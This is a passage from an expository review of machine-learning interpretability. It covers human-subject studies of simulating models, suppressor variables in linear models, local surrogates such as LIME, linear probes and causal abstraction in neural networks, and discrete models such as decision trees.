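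*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compares different kinds of model by counting the arithmetic and logical operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a particular input. Because the count measures a single run rather than the size of the model, it can vary between inputs. In the paper's example of a decision tree, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that reaches it after ten takes 32.

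The researchers tested the measure on 1,000 people, using decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. All the models were trained on artificial data with two, three or five variables. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input. For logistic regression and the neural networks, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank boxes for redoing them. The researchers chose the inputs so that the answer changed half the time, so nobody could do well by always repeating their first answer.

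As the number of operations rose, people took longer and got fewer answers right on the two tasks combined. With the largest networks, they could no longer do the tasks. The results also matched the common view that decision trees and logistic regression are easier to work with than neural networks, although Slack and colleagues limit this finding to the models, data and layouts they used.

This is good evidence that people find shorter calculations easier to carry out, but weak evidence about memory. For the arithmetic, participants had an on-screen box for every intermediate result, so they had little to remember. Slips alone could produce the fall in accuracy. Someone who makes a mistake in one operation in a hundred will get 84 per cent of 17-operation runs right, but only 72 per cent of 32-operation runs.

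Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as setting a lower bound. If people cannot do them, nobody should call the model interpretable in this local sense, but success does not show any further understanding of the model. They defend the tasks with the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. Being able to do the calculation is valuable in itself to the lawyer, who may want to check the score and argue about how much a small change in the facts would have altered it.

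### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People also use models as advisers, and must then judge when to follow a prediction and when to overrule it. Someone who can calculate the prediction may still be bad at this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured the two abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The model had either two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well.

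The two models gave the same rounded prices for all the ordinary apartments and were almost equally accurate. Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups on these apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The group that saw two weights was best at guessing the model's predictions. In an unplanned comparison, the group that saw eight weights was worse than the other three groups, two of which saw no weights. Eight weights may have been too much to deal with, while people who saw none could rely on the feel for the model's prices they had gained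 in practice. This is the result that best fits the memory argument.

The advantage did not carry over to how people used the model. Those who saw the two-variable model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-variable model with its weights hidden. People would have estimated the ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model's predictions. The two-variable group did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

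The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high. Participants who could see the weights could see the reason for the mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's price than participants who could not. The group with two visible weights, which had the simplest and clearest model, gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worse than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report much the same results from their second experiment.

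Two explanations seemed possible for why people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. They may have worked out the model's prediction and fixed on that price before they thought about the apartment, or the weights may have distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't, which is consistent with either explanation.

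The fourth experiment helps to separate the two explanations. People no longer had to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw its weights were still worse at correcting its mistakes, so fixing on one's own guess cannot fully explain the difference. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that too much detail distracts people from unusual cases.

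If studying a model's weights leaves people less attention for the case the model is judging, then the limits of memory and attention are a reason not to show people the weights, as well as a reason to keep models small. In these experiments, people could easily predict what a model with two visible weights would do, but they did not use that knowledge to question it. Telling them which cases were unusual helped more than showing them how the model worked.

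Dinu and colleagues instead asked people to choose the more accurate of two models. They trained one model on Airbnb listings from New York and another on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Each of 796 participants made ten such choices using bar charts that showed which variables mattered most to each model. The charts had from one to 19 bars.

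The charts came from four sources. Two were ridge and lasso regression, linear models that keep their weights small in different ways. The third was SHAP, which divides a complex model's prediction among its input variables. The fourth was random numbers, shown to some participants as a control. The dense version of the data had 19 numerical variables, and the sparse version had eight more, most of them yes-or-no categories. The table shows how often people chose the better model.

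| Source of the chart | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of bars made a difference. They estimated the effect of each additional variable at 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06) on the scale of their statistical analysis, where zero means no effect. Ridge regression, which they regard as the simplest method, did best on the dense data and worst on the sparse data, where people did better with random numbers than with ridge regression.

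Participants scored 60.2 per cent with random numbers, so they were partly using something other than the bars. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they chose whichever model displayed the lower error, although the instructions told them not to rely on this alone. That strategy would have given the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which is close to the actual results. It is therefore hard to rank the explanations by these percentages.

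The experiment is consistent with the finding that people can predict a model more easily when it has two visible weights. Cutting a bar chart of important variables from 19 bars to three simplifies the explanation but not the model, and nobody can calculate a prediction from either chart. Dinu and colleagues accept the earlier experiments as evidence about simulatability, but doubt that simulatability is a good proxy for other kinds of interpretability. Their result supports that doubt for one task, on which novices did only slightly better than chance under most conditions.

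### Rules that people find convincing

A person can also accept or reject an explanation without applying it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule plausible to the extent that a user is likely to accept it as an explanation for a prediction, and they call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. A model can be highly comprehensible in this sense without being plausible. For example, a model that always predicts the most common outcome is as easy to apply as any model could be, but few people would accept "this is what usually happens" as an explanation of a particular case.

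Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules that a computer had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the areas people weakly preferred longer ones.

People may prefer longer rules because of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Adding a condition to a rule cannot increase the number of cases it covers, but the extra detail may make the rule sound more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues also discuss whether people favour conditions they recognise, regardless of how much those conditions contribute to the prediction. Such explanations should make researchers wary of treating plausibility as a goal, because if the preference for long rules comes from a reasoning error, a program designed to satisfy it exploits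 that error.

People can also have good reasons to prefer a longer rule. Adding "and is close to the centre" to "this flat is expensive because it has three bedrooms" makes the rule longer, but may answer the reader's next question. A preference alone does not show whether a person has been misled or better informed. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people who preferred the longer rule could also apply it, or tell when it was wrong.

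Opinions about how understandable a model is raise a similar problem. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable they found various models. According to Slack and colleagues, people rated decision trees as more understandable than sets of rules. Lage and colleagues list the same work among studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. They suggest that such studies may conflict with others because they use different notions of interpretability, models or tasks. Also in 2011, Huysmans and colleagues studied how formats such as decision tables and binary trees affected both people's accuracy on a task and their stated confidence, according to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

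In the alien experiments, people's ratings of difficulty closely followed their response times, but neither was clearly related to their accuracy. Lage and colleagues point out that the ratings may have followed response times partly because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so slow tasks may seem difficult to them. If so, asking people how large a rule set they are willing to use would measure how much work they expect it to be. But a rule set that takes little work to use can still lead people to miss the model's mistakes.

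### The mind's own building blocks

Some of the best psychological evidence for the conjecture comes from Feldman's work on how people learn concepts. Lage and colleagues report that in 2000 he found that the difficulty of learning a concept correlates with its Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest formula for it using AND, OR and NOT. The formula for "round and red" mentions properties twice, while "round or red, but not both" needs a formula that mentions properties four times (round and not red, or red and not round), so the second concept should be harder to learn. Unlike a count of written rules, Boolean complexity does not increase when a writer adds redundant conditions.

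Formal simplicity, when measured by length, depends on which operations one takes as basic. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that what people find easy to learn and process depends on which operations the human mind has available, and that formal simplicity is generally a poor guide to it.

One of his examples is symmetry. Repeating a shape means copying it and moving the copy to the side. Making a mirror-symmetric pattern also requires reversing the copy. Although symmetry takes this extra operation, people notice it more easily than repetition.

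The same operation can also be easier or harder depending on the material. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it much harder to associate a taste with pain. Seven-month-old babies who have heard made-up words such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the same pattern, in which the second syllable repeats, in new words such as "bapopo". Adults failed to learn similar patterns of nouns and verbs, such as noun, verb, verb, although they could easily tell nouns from verbs and could learn repetition patterns made of other categories, such as animals and clothes. A measure based only on the form of the pattern cannot explain this difference in difficulty.

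Endress concludes that formal complexity cannot be what makes these tasks hard. This is too strong if it means that complexity has no effect. His examples show that a formal measure fails when comparing different kinds of material. Longer formulas may still be harder when the material is held fixed, and Feldman's correlation and the response times for the alien rules are both evidence that they often are.

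When people do choose the simpler explanation, Endress thinks they may be choosing the one that is easier to process. He discusses an experiment by Pacer and Lombrozo about a patient who has lost weight and feels tired. One explanation is that a reduced appetite caused the weight loss and insomnia caused the tiredness. Another adds that depression caused both the reduced appetite and the insomnia. People preferred the second explanation even though it has three causes instead of two, so measuring simplicity by counting the parts of an explanation would have predicted the wrong choice. They were minimising the number of unexplained causes, and the second explanation leaves only one instead of two. Endress thinks depression helps because it groups the other facts into a single item, as "CIA" does with three letters.

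An added part does not always help in this way. In the study by Lage and colleagues, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a combination of conditions had its own name. The researchers had expected names to speed people up, since the rules no longer had to spell the combination out. They suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather deal with one long line than two short ones. Participants already knew what depression was, whereas the names in the alien rules were new and came with definitions to read. Lage and colleagues leave open whether names help once people are familiar with them or use them more often, which they say later studies could test.

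Endress recommends that any measure of simplicity for human learners start from the operations available to them. Nobody has a complete list of these operations, though researchers can try to infer them from what people find easy. A measure built this way would be more accurate, but simplicity was attractive as a proxy largely because it could be measured without experiments on people. Researchers might also have to repeat the experiments for different readers, since Endress notes that experts in fields such as chess, ornithology and mathematics represent their subject differently from other people.

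## Linearity

In the experiments with New York apartments, people were best at guessing the predictions of a linear model with two visible weights. Researchers often treat linear models as the standard example of an interpretable model. They also fit linear models to complicated models to explain them, and look for linear structure inside neural networks.

A linear model of *n* inputs has the form

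*f*(*x*) = *β* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *β* is a constant and the *w*s are weights. In the price equation, *β* is 40 and the weights are 30 for bedrooms and −5 for kilometres.

### What linearity gives a reader

Räz lists four properties that help people grasp a linear model. Its graph is flat, its weights give the effects of the inputs, its inputs do not interact, and the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. These properties overlap, but they help in different ways.

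The flat graph of a linear model contributes least to its interpretability. With two inputs the graph is a tilted sheet, which is easy to picture, but with more inputs it is a hyperplane, which cannot be drawn. Räz finds it implausible that a linear model stops being interpretable for that reason alone. The weights help more, because a reader can turn each one into a statement about the model's behaviour, such as "a bedroom adds 30 dollars". Because the inputs do not interact, this statement holds at any distance, and the reader can think about one input at a time.

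Only linear models have the last property, the constant response, which lets a reader infer what the model does everywhere from what it does in one place. A reader can work out the whole price equation from three prices: 40 dollars for a studio in the centre, 70 for a one-bedroom flat in the centre, and 35 for a studio a kilometre away. The reader can then correctly predict 110 dollars for three bedrooms at four kilometres. The small price network gives 70, 120 and 70 dollars for the same three flats. A reader who assumed it was linear would conclude that a bedroom always adds 50 dollars and distance makes no difference, and would predict 220 dollars for a flat that the network prices at 110.

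A model can keep some of these properties and lose others. If it adds up a separate curve for each input, the inputs still do not interact, but the reader has to know a whole curve for each input instead of a single weight. Monotonic models keep fewer of these properties. A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) give the example of a used car, whose estimated value should never rise with the distance driven. They report that a key question for interpretability in practice is whether a model can guarantee this.

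The small price network is monotonic in both inputs, since an extra bedroom never lowers the price and extra distance never raises it. A reader who knows this can anticipate the direction in which any single change would move the price without calculating, which is part of what de Regt and Dieks ask for. The reader still cannot tell whether the price will rise or fall when two changes have opposite effects. Adding one bedroom and one kilometre raises the price of the three-bedroom flat at four kilometres from 110 dollars to 125, but lowers the price of a one-bedroom flat there from 60 dollars to 50.

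Monotonic models can also be large. Gupta and colleagues store a function as a table of its values at the corners of the input space and fill in the rest by interpolation. With two values per input, a model with 16 inputs has 65,536 parameters. Each parameter has a clear meaning, because it is the model's output for one combination of inputs. Nobody could keep the whole table in mind, but a reader can remember the guaranteed direction of an input's effect.

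### Can anyone read off the weights?

A weight depends on the unit of its input. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a model that diagnoses cancer when

0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (a measure of shape) + 0.5 × (percentage growth) > 10.

A feature's weight depends on its unit of measurement, so comparing weights does not reliably show which feature matters more. Size has a weight of 0.3 and growth has a weight of 0.5, but if the doctors measure size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30 and the model still gives the same diagnoses. Huber and colleagues also object that a sum of size, shape and growth has no medical meaning, and conclude that linear models are not unconditionally interpretable.

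The objection about units applies more to comparisons between weights than to the weights themselves. "Thirty dollars per bedroom" and "minus five dollars per kilometre" remain true in any unit if converted correctly. Each term in the price equation is an amount of money, so adding the terms makes sense. The tumour score is harder to defend because its points measure nothing outside the model, so a doctor could calculate a score of 10 without knowing what it means.

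Whether a model is linear also depends on what counts as an input. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, define linearity relative to a fixed set of input features and point out that a different set changes which models are linear. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, show how adding inputs can undo the benefits of linearity. They start with a model that predicts the logarithm of the expected size of an insurance claim from the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's age, then add the square of the vehicle's age, the product of the two ages, and the product of sex and driver's age.

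The model is still a weighted sum, so it is linear in this longer list of inputs. But if *β*₁ is the weight on the driver's age, *β*₄ the weight on the product of the ages and *β*₆ the weight on the product with sex (1 for men and 0 for women), then an extra year of the driver's age adds

*β*₁ + *β*₄ × (vehicle age) + *β*₆ × (sex)

to the logarithm. Nobody can hold the product of two ages fixed while changing one of them, so *β*₁ no longer states the effect of a year. Even without the added terms, a year would multiply the expected claim by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount.

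### Suppressor variables

Even a linear model with two inputs in the same unit can mislead. Suppose a shop weighs fruit in bowls of various weights. The first reading, *x*₁, is the weight of the fruit and the bowl together, *z* + *t*, and the second, *x*₂, is the weight of the empty bowl, *t*. The best model for the weight of the fruit is

*z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂,

with weights of 1 and −1. It makes no errors. If the shop chooses bowls without regard to the fruit, *x*₂ alone says nothing about *z*, yet its weight is as large as that of *x*₁. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations to show that reading weights as importance gives the wrong impression.

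An input like *x*₂ is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the quantity the model predicts, but improves the prediction by removing unwanted variation from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the appropriate baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

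The weight on a suppressor can exceed the weight on the informative input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse a case in which *x*₁ is the signal plus noise and *x*₂ is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, the best weight on *x*₂ is −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight on *x*₁. With *c* = 0.5 and *s*₁ four times *s*₂, the weight on *x*₂ is twice as large in magnitude as the weight on *x*₁.

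The coefficient of −1 on the empty bowl is arguably correct, since it describes what the model computes. If someone increases *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output falls. But if someone puts the fruit in a heavier bowl, both readings rise and the output stays the same. Whether the model "uses" the weight of the bowl depends on which of these changes the question is about.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance at work or to remove the attribute's influence from another input, and an auditor who sees only the weights cannot tell which. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no trained model is simple enough to have a single interpretation without knowledge of how its data arose. This is true when the reader wants to learn about people or diseases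 from the model. Räz sets such questions aside and asks only whether people understand the function, and the weights are enough for that.

A method called Pattern partly solves this problem by relating the fitted model's output to each input separately, instead of reading the model's weights. In the shop, the model's output is the weight of the fruit, which is unrelated to the weight of the bowl, so Pattern gives *x*₂ a score of zero. The scores describe the data but no longer describe the formula. Using fewer inputs does not solve the problem, because an input kept in a sparse model may still be a suppressor, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

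### Straight lines through curved data

Suppressors can mislead even when the true relationship is linear. When the relationship is curved, a linear model's weights can go wrong in another way. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a simulation. In records from a medical study with 14,407 participants and 79 variables, the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that depended only on age and body mass index. They then gradually changed the effect of body mass index from linear to quadratic.

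They compared a linear model with gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many decision trees. The linear model was a logistic regression that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It predicted better until the curvature reached a certain level, but even moderate curvature made it put weight on variables that played no part in producing the outcomes. A likely reason is that a straight line cannot show that, say, both very thin and very heavy people are at higher risk, so any other variable that happens to be higher at both extremes can make up some of the difference.

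Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the trees can be more interpretable than the linear model, even when equally accurate. But they define an interpretable model as one whose use of its inputs people can understand. The linear model did use the irrelevant variables, and its weights correctly showed this, whereas nobody could follow hundreds of trees by hand. The trees' advantage was a better connection to the process behind the data. A doctor looking for causes of death would want that connection, but someone checking a calculation would not need it.

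The weights of a linear model fitted to a curved relationship also depend on who is in the data. Lin and colleagues note that the best linear approximation can change when the inputs take different values, even if the underlying rule stays the same. If an outcome equals *x*², for example, the best straight line has a slope of 1 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 for values between 1 and 2. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore fit their models correctly and still report quite different effects for the same variable.

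### Linear near one input

A short enough piece of a curve looks straight. LIME and similar methods rely on this when they fit a simple surrogate to a complicated model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. Haufe and colleagues quote an example from LIME's creators in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

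The result depends on which inputs count as similar. At four kilometres from the centre, the small price network gives a price of 60 dollars for one or two bedrooms, 110 for three, 160 for four and 210 for five. The price of the three-bedroom flat could be explained by fitting a straight line to the prices of flats with two to four bedrooms, which gives a slope of 50 dollars per bedroom. Including flats with one and five bedrooms reduces the slope to 40. For the two-bedroom flat, a line fitted to flats with one to three bedrooms has a slope of 25 dollars per bedroom, although the second bedroom adds nothing to the price and the third adds 50 dollars.

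Parity is a worse case for linear surrogates. Flipping any one of the ten switches always reverses the answer, so a surrogate fitted to these single flips gives every switch a large weight. Flipping two switches restores the original answer, which this surrogate gets wrong. A surrogate fitted to all 1,024 settings gives every switch a weight of zero. Both surrogates are the best linear fit to the inputs they cover, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the switches matter.

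Methods that sample nearby inputs can also give different explanations on different runs. Lundberg and colleagues report that methods which treat the model as a closed box can be slow, and that their explanations vary with the sample when there are many input features. Taking more samples reduces this variation but does not help with suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a linear model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input feature, is its list of weights. A perfect local copy of the fruit model would therefore still give the empty bowl a weight of −1. Haufe and colleagues list LIME among the methods that credit suppressors, and object that its creators never defined which features it should highlight.

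Someone with access to a network's insides can avoid the approximation. In the small price network, the only non-linear step is the choice between zero and a positive value for each activation. Both activations are positive for the three-bedroom flat. If one holds that fact fixed, the whole network reduces to

price = 100 + 50*b* − 35*d*,

which is exact for every flat that leaves both activations positive. It gives 10 dollars for a one-bedroom flat at the same distance, which the network prices at 60, because there *h*₁ is zero.

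The same approach works for attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one word's position to another's. Attention takes a weighted sum of lists of numbers computed at earlier words. The model calculates the weights afresh for each text, so they are not parameters. For example, when completing "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", attention might put a weight of 0.9 on "Juana" and 0.1 on "Kristi". Holding these weights fixed makes this step linear, so a reader can trace how much each name contributed to the answer "Juana".

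This account is exact for that sentence, but its simplicity comes from taking the attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as given. It doesn't explain why Juana got the larger weight, which is most of what the model had to compute. If the sentence had said that Juana gave the mango away, the weights would have to change, and the linear account doesn't predict how.

### Directions inside a network

Researchers also look for quantities that a network itself represents linearly. A layer with 1,000 activations produces 1,000 numbers for each input, which can be treated as a point in 1,000-dimensional space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents that pass through the origin. In the most familiar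 case, a feature such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a single direction, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present.

To find such a direction, researchers train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a property from the activations. The price network shows how this can work. Neither of its activations stands for the number of bedrooms. But whenever both are positive,

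*b* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 3)/2,

so a linear probe can recover the number of bedrooms exactly. For the three-bedroom flat, with activations of 2 and 1, it gives (2 + 1 + 3)/2 = 3.

In this example, the network's next layer computes 25*h*₁ − 10*h*₂ and never forms the sum that the probe uses. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it in that form. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations along the proposed direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

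The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent every feature this way. Researchers often also assume that a layer's activations are the sum of all its feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This does not follow from being able to read each feature linearly. Suppose the activations are (3, 1), and later parts of the network read the first number, the second number and their total. All three readings are linear, with values of 3, 1 and 4, but adding the corresponding directions in these amounts gives 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) + 4(1, 1) = (7, 5), not (3, 1).

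The evidence for the weak form is fairly good. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found approximately linear directions for high-level concepts in neural networks. It also reports that the fit is seldom perfect. In one experiment, a measure of how well the directions line up rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below its maximum. Removing non-linear steps from DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model, improved both this alignment and how well linear probes carried over to new conditions. Linearity is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on the network's design.

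Some evidence counts against the strong form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found features in language models that need more than one dimension and cannot be broken down into separate one-dimensional features. For example, if a network placed the seven days of the week around a circle, two coordinates would locate each day, but neither would mean anything alone. No single direction could keep the days in order with Sunday next to Monday, because projecting a circle onto a line folds one half over the other.

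The circle still lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. It is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it fits the hypothesis as Sutter and colleagues define it. They nevertheless cite Engels and colleagues as evidence of non-linear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls these features multi-dimensional but linear. It adds that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a non-linear representation that played a causal role in a pretrained large language model.

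Smaller networks provide a clearer counterexample. According to the same paper, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols, and found "onion" representations that are plainly non-linear. Storing information by magnitude shows how a linear reading can fail. For example, one could store the digits 3, 7 and 1 as the single number 3.71, with each digit at a tenth of the scale of the one before. No linear function can read the second digit from such numbers, because it would have to give 7 for both 3.71 and 4.71, and a linear function of one variable that gives the same output for two different inputs gives that output for every input.

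Whether a representation is linear can also depend on which variable the researcher looks for, as it did with parity. A network that plays a board game might record, for each piece, whether it belongs to the player about to move, and separately record whose turn it is. A linear probe would easily find both. A probe for whether the piece is black would have to combine them, because a piece is black if it belongs to the mover and black is to move, or if neither is true. A linear probe can classify at most three of these four combinations correctly, so if all four are equally common, its accuracy is at best 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A researcher who probed only for "black" might conclude that the network represents the board non-linearly.

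### When the map can be anything

Sutter and colleagues show why it is dangerous to respond to such cases by letting probes and other methods look for non-linear representations too. They study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network.

One algorithm for completing the sentence about the mango first works out whether the names come in the order Juana, Kristi, Juana or the order Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and then chooses the name that isn't the giver's. The researcher picks a layer of the network and an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result, the order of the names. The researcher runs the network on two sentences, copies those numbers from one run into the other, reverses the map and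 lets the network finish. If the proposal is right, the network should give the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which it does.

Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy. If the map can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, it can do little more than choose directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions, for any algorithm, some such map gives perfect accuracy. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep enough information to distinguish any two inputs, and every output must be reachable by setting that layer's activations. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

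Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any intermediate result the algorithm needs from them. Since every output is reachable, the reversed map can produce activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm requires. A network that multiplied correctly and met the conditions would therefore fit long multiplication and repeated addition equally well, and the test would no longer distinguish between these clearly different procedures.

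A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. With a non-linear map, the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size, including those that couldn't do the task. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random parameters.

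A second task gave similar results. Small networks learned to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. With linear maps, accuracy for two of the proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, which suggested that the relevant information was easier to locate in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, this pattern disappeared, and accuracy was near its maximum in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random parameters. One algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed at around 50 per cent under every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small.

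### A fact about networks or a rule for explanations

Experiments with Pythia offer some evidence that linear maps track what a network has learned. If they do so better than other maps of limited power, linearity is more than a rule that researchers impose to keep their tests strict. The largest model began to complete the sentences correctly only after about 3,000 steps of training. A powerful non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify it formally.

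However, a less powerful non-linear map also needed some training of the model before it could match the algorithm perfectly, so limited power may explain part of the result. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can supply some of the answer.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives more direct evidence that linear maps can mislead by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps, but allowing more general linear maps made such false pathways more likely, so requiring a map to be linear did not rule them out.

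The restriction is useful even if the hypothesis is false for some features, because it limits how much an explanation can contribute by itself, so a wrong one can fail. This reason for simplicity differs from the one that began with the price equation. The simplicity of a rotation of 1,000 activations helps only because a map that can do little computation leaves more of it to the network. The rotation contains far more numbers than anyone could read, and its simplicity does not help a person understand it.

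Other restrictions could serve the same purpose. Researchers had already debated how powerful a probe should be, and had proposed controlling for its ability to memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues suggest considering whether a map works on new cases. They trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with names that had appeared in training, so ordinary test data would not have exposed the failure. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise see no way to avoid a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

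## Discreteness

A discrete system has only finitely many distinguishable states or rules. The usual examples are decision trees, rule lists and programs that work with whole numbers. By contrast, the output of a linear model and the activations of a neural network can take any value in a range. Researchers who want an interpretable model often choose a discrete one or try to turn a continuous model into one.

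### Cases, steps and names

Suppose a decision tree predicts whether a flat costs more than 100 dollars a night. The tree first checks whether the flat is within five kilometres of the centre, and predicts "cheap" if it isn't. If it is, the tree checks whether the flat has at least three bedrooms, and predicts "expensive" if it does. If the flat has fewer, the tree predicts "expensive" if there is a parking space and "cheap" if there isn't.

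Discreteness is meant to bring three benefits, and this tree has all of them. A reader can list every case, because there are only four paths. Each step has a yes-or-no answer, so a reader can check it exactly. The groups of flats at the ends of the paths are easy to name, for example as "large central flats".

An integer risk score has the same benefits. A hospital might give patients two points for a previous fall and one point each for being over 80, taking sedatives and having poor eyesight, and treat anyone with three or more points as high risk. These factors can combine in 16 ways, eight of which are high risk: the seven with a previous fall and at least one other factor, and the one with all three other factors but no fall. A nurse can check any total in her head. The score is a weighted sum until a threshold turns the total into a decision, so a model can be nearly linear and discrete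 at once.

A discrete system can still be hard to interpret. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so every neural network run on a computer is already discrete. A layer of 1,000 activations with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 4,800 digits. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) mentions a proof that any Transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with fixed precision can be expressed as a formula in a type of logic, but knowing that such a formula exists doesn't help anyone understand the network. Discreteness helps only if the states are few enough to list or follow a pattern that someone can state.

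### Thresholds

The simplest way to make a continuous input discrete is to put a threshold on it, such as five kilometres from the centre. This treats nearly identical cases differently. The tree classifies a three-bedroom flat as "expensive" at 4.99 kilometres and "cheap" at 5.01, although twenty metres hardly matter to a guest. In the linear price equation, that difference changes the price by only ten cents. The path through the tree also doesn't show how close a flat was to getting the other label.

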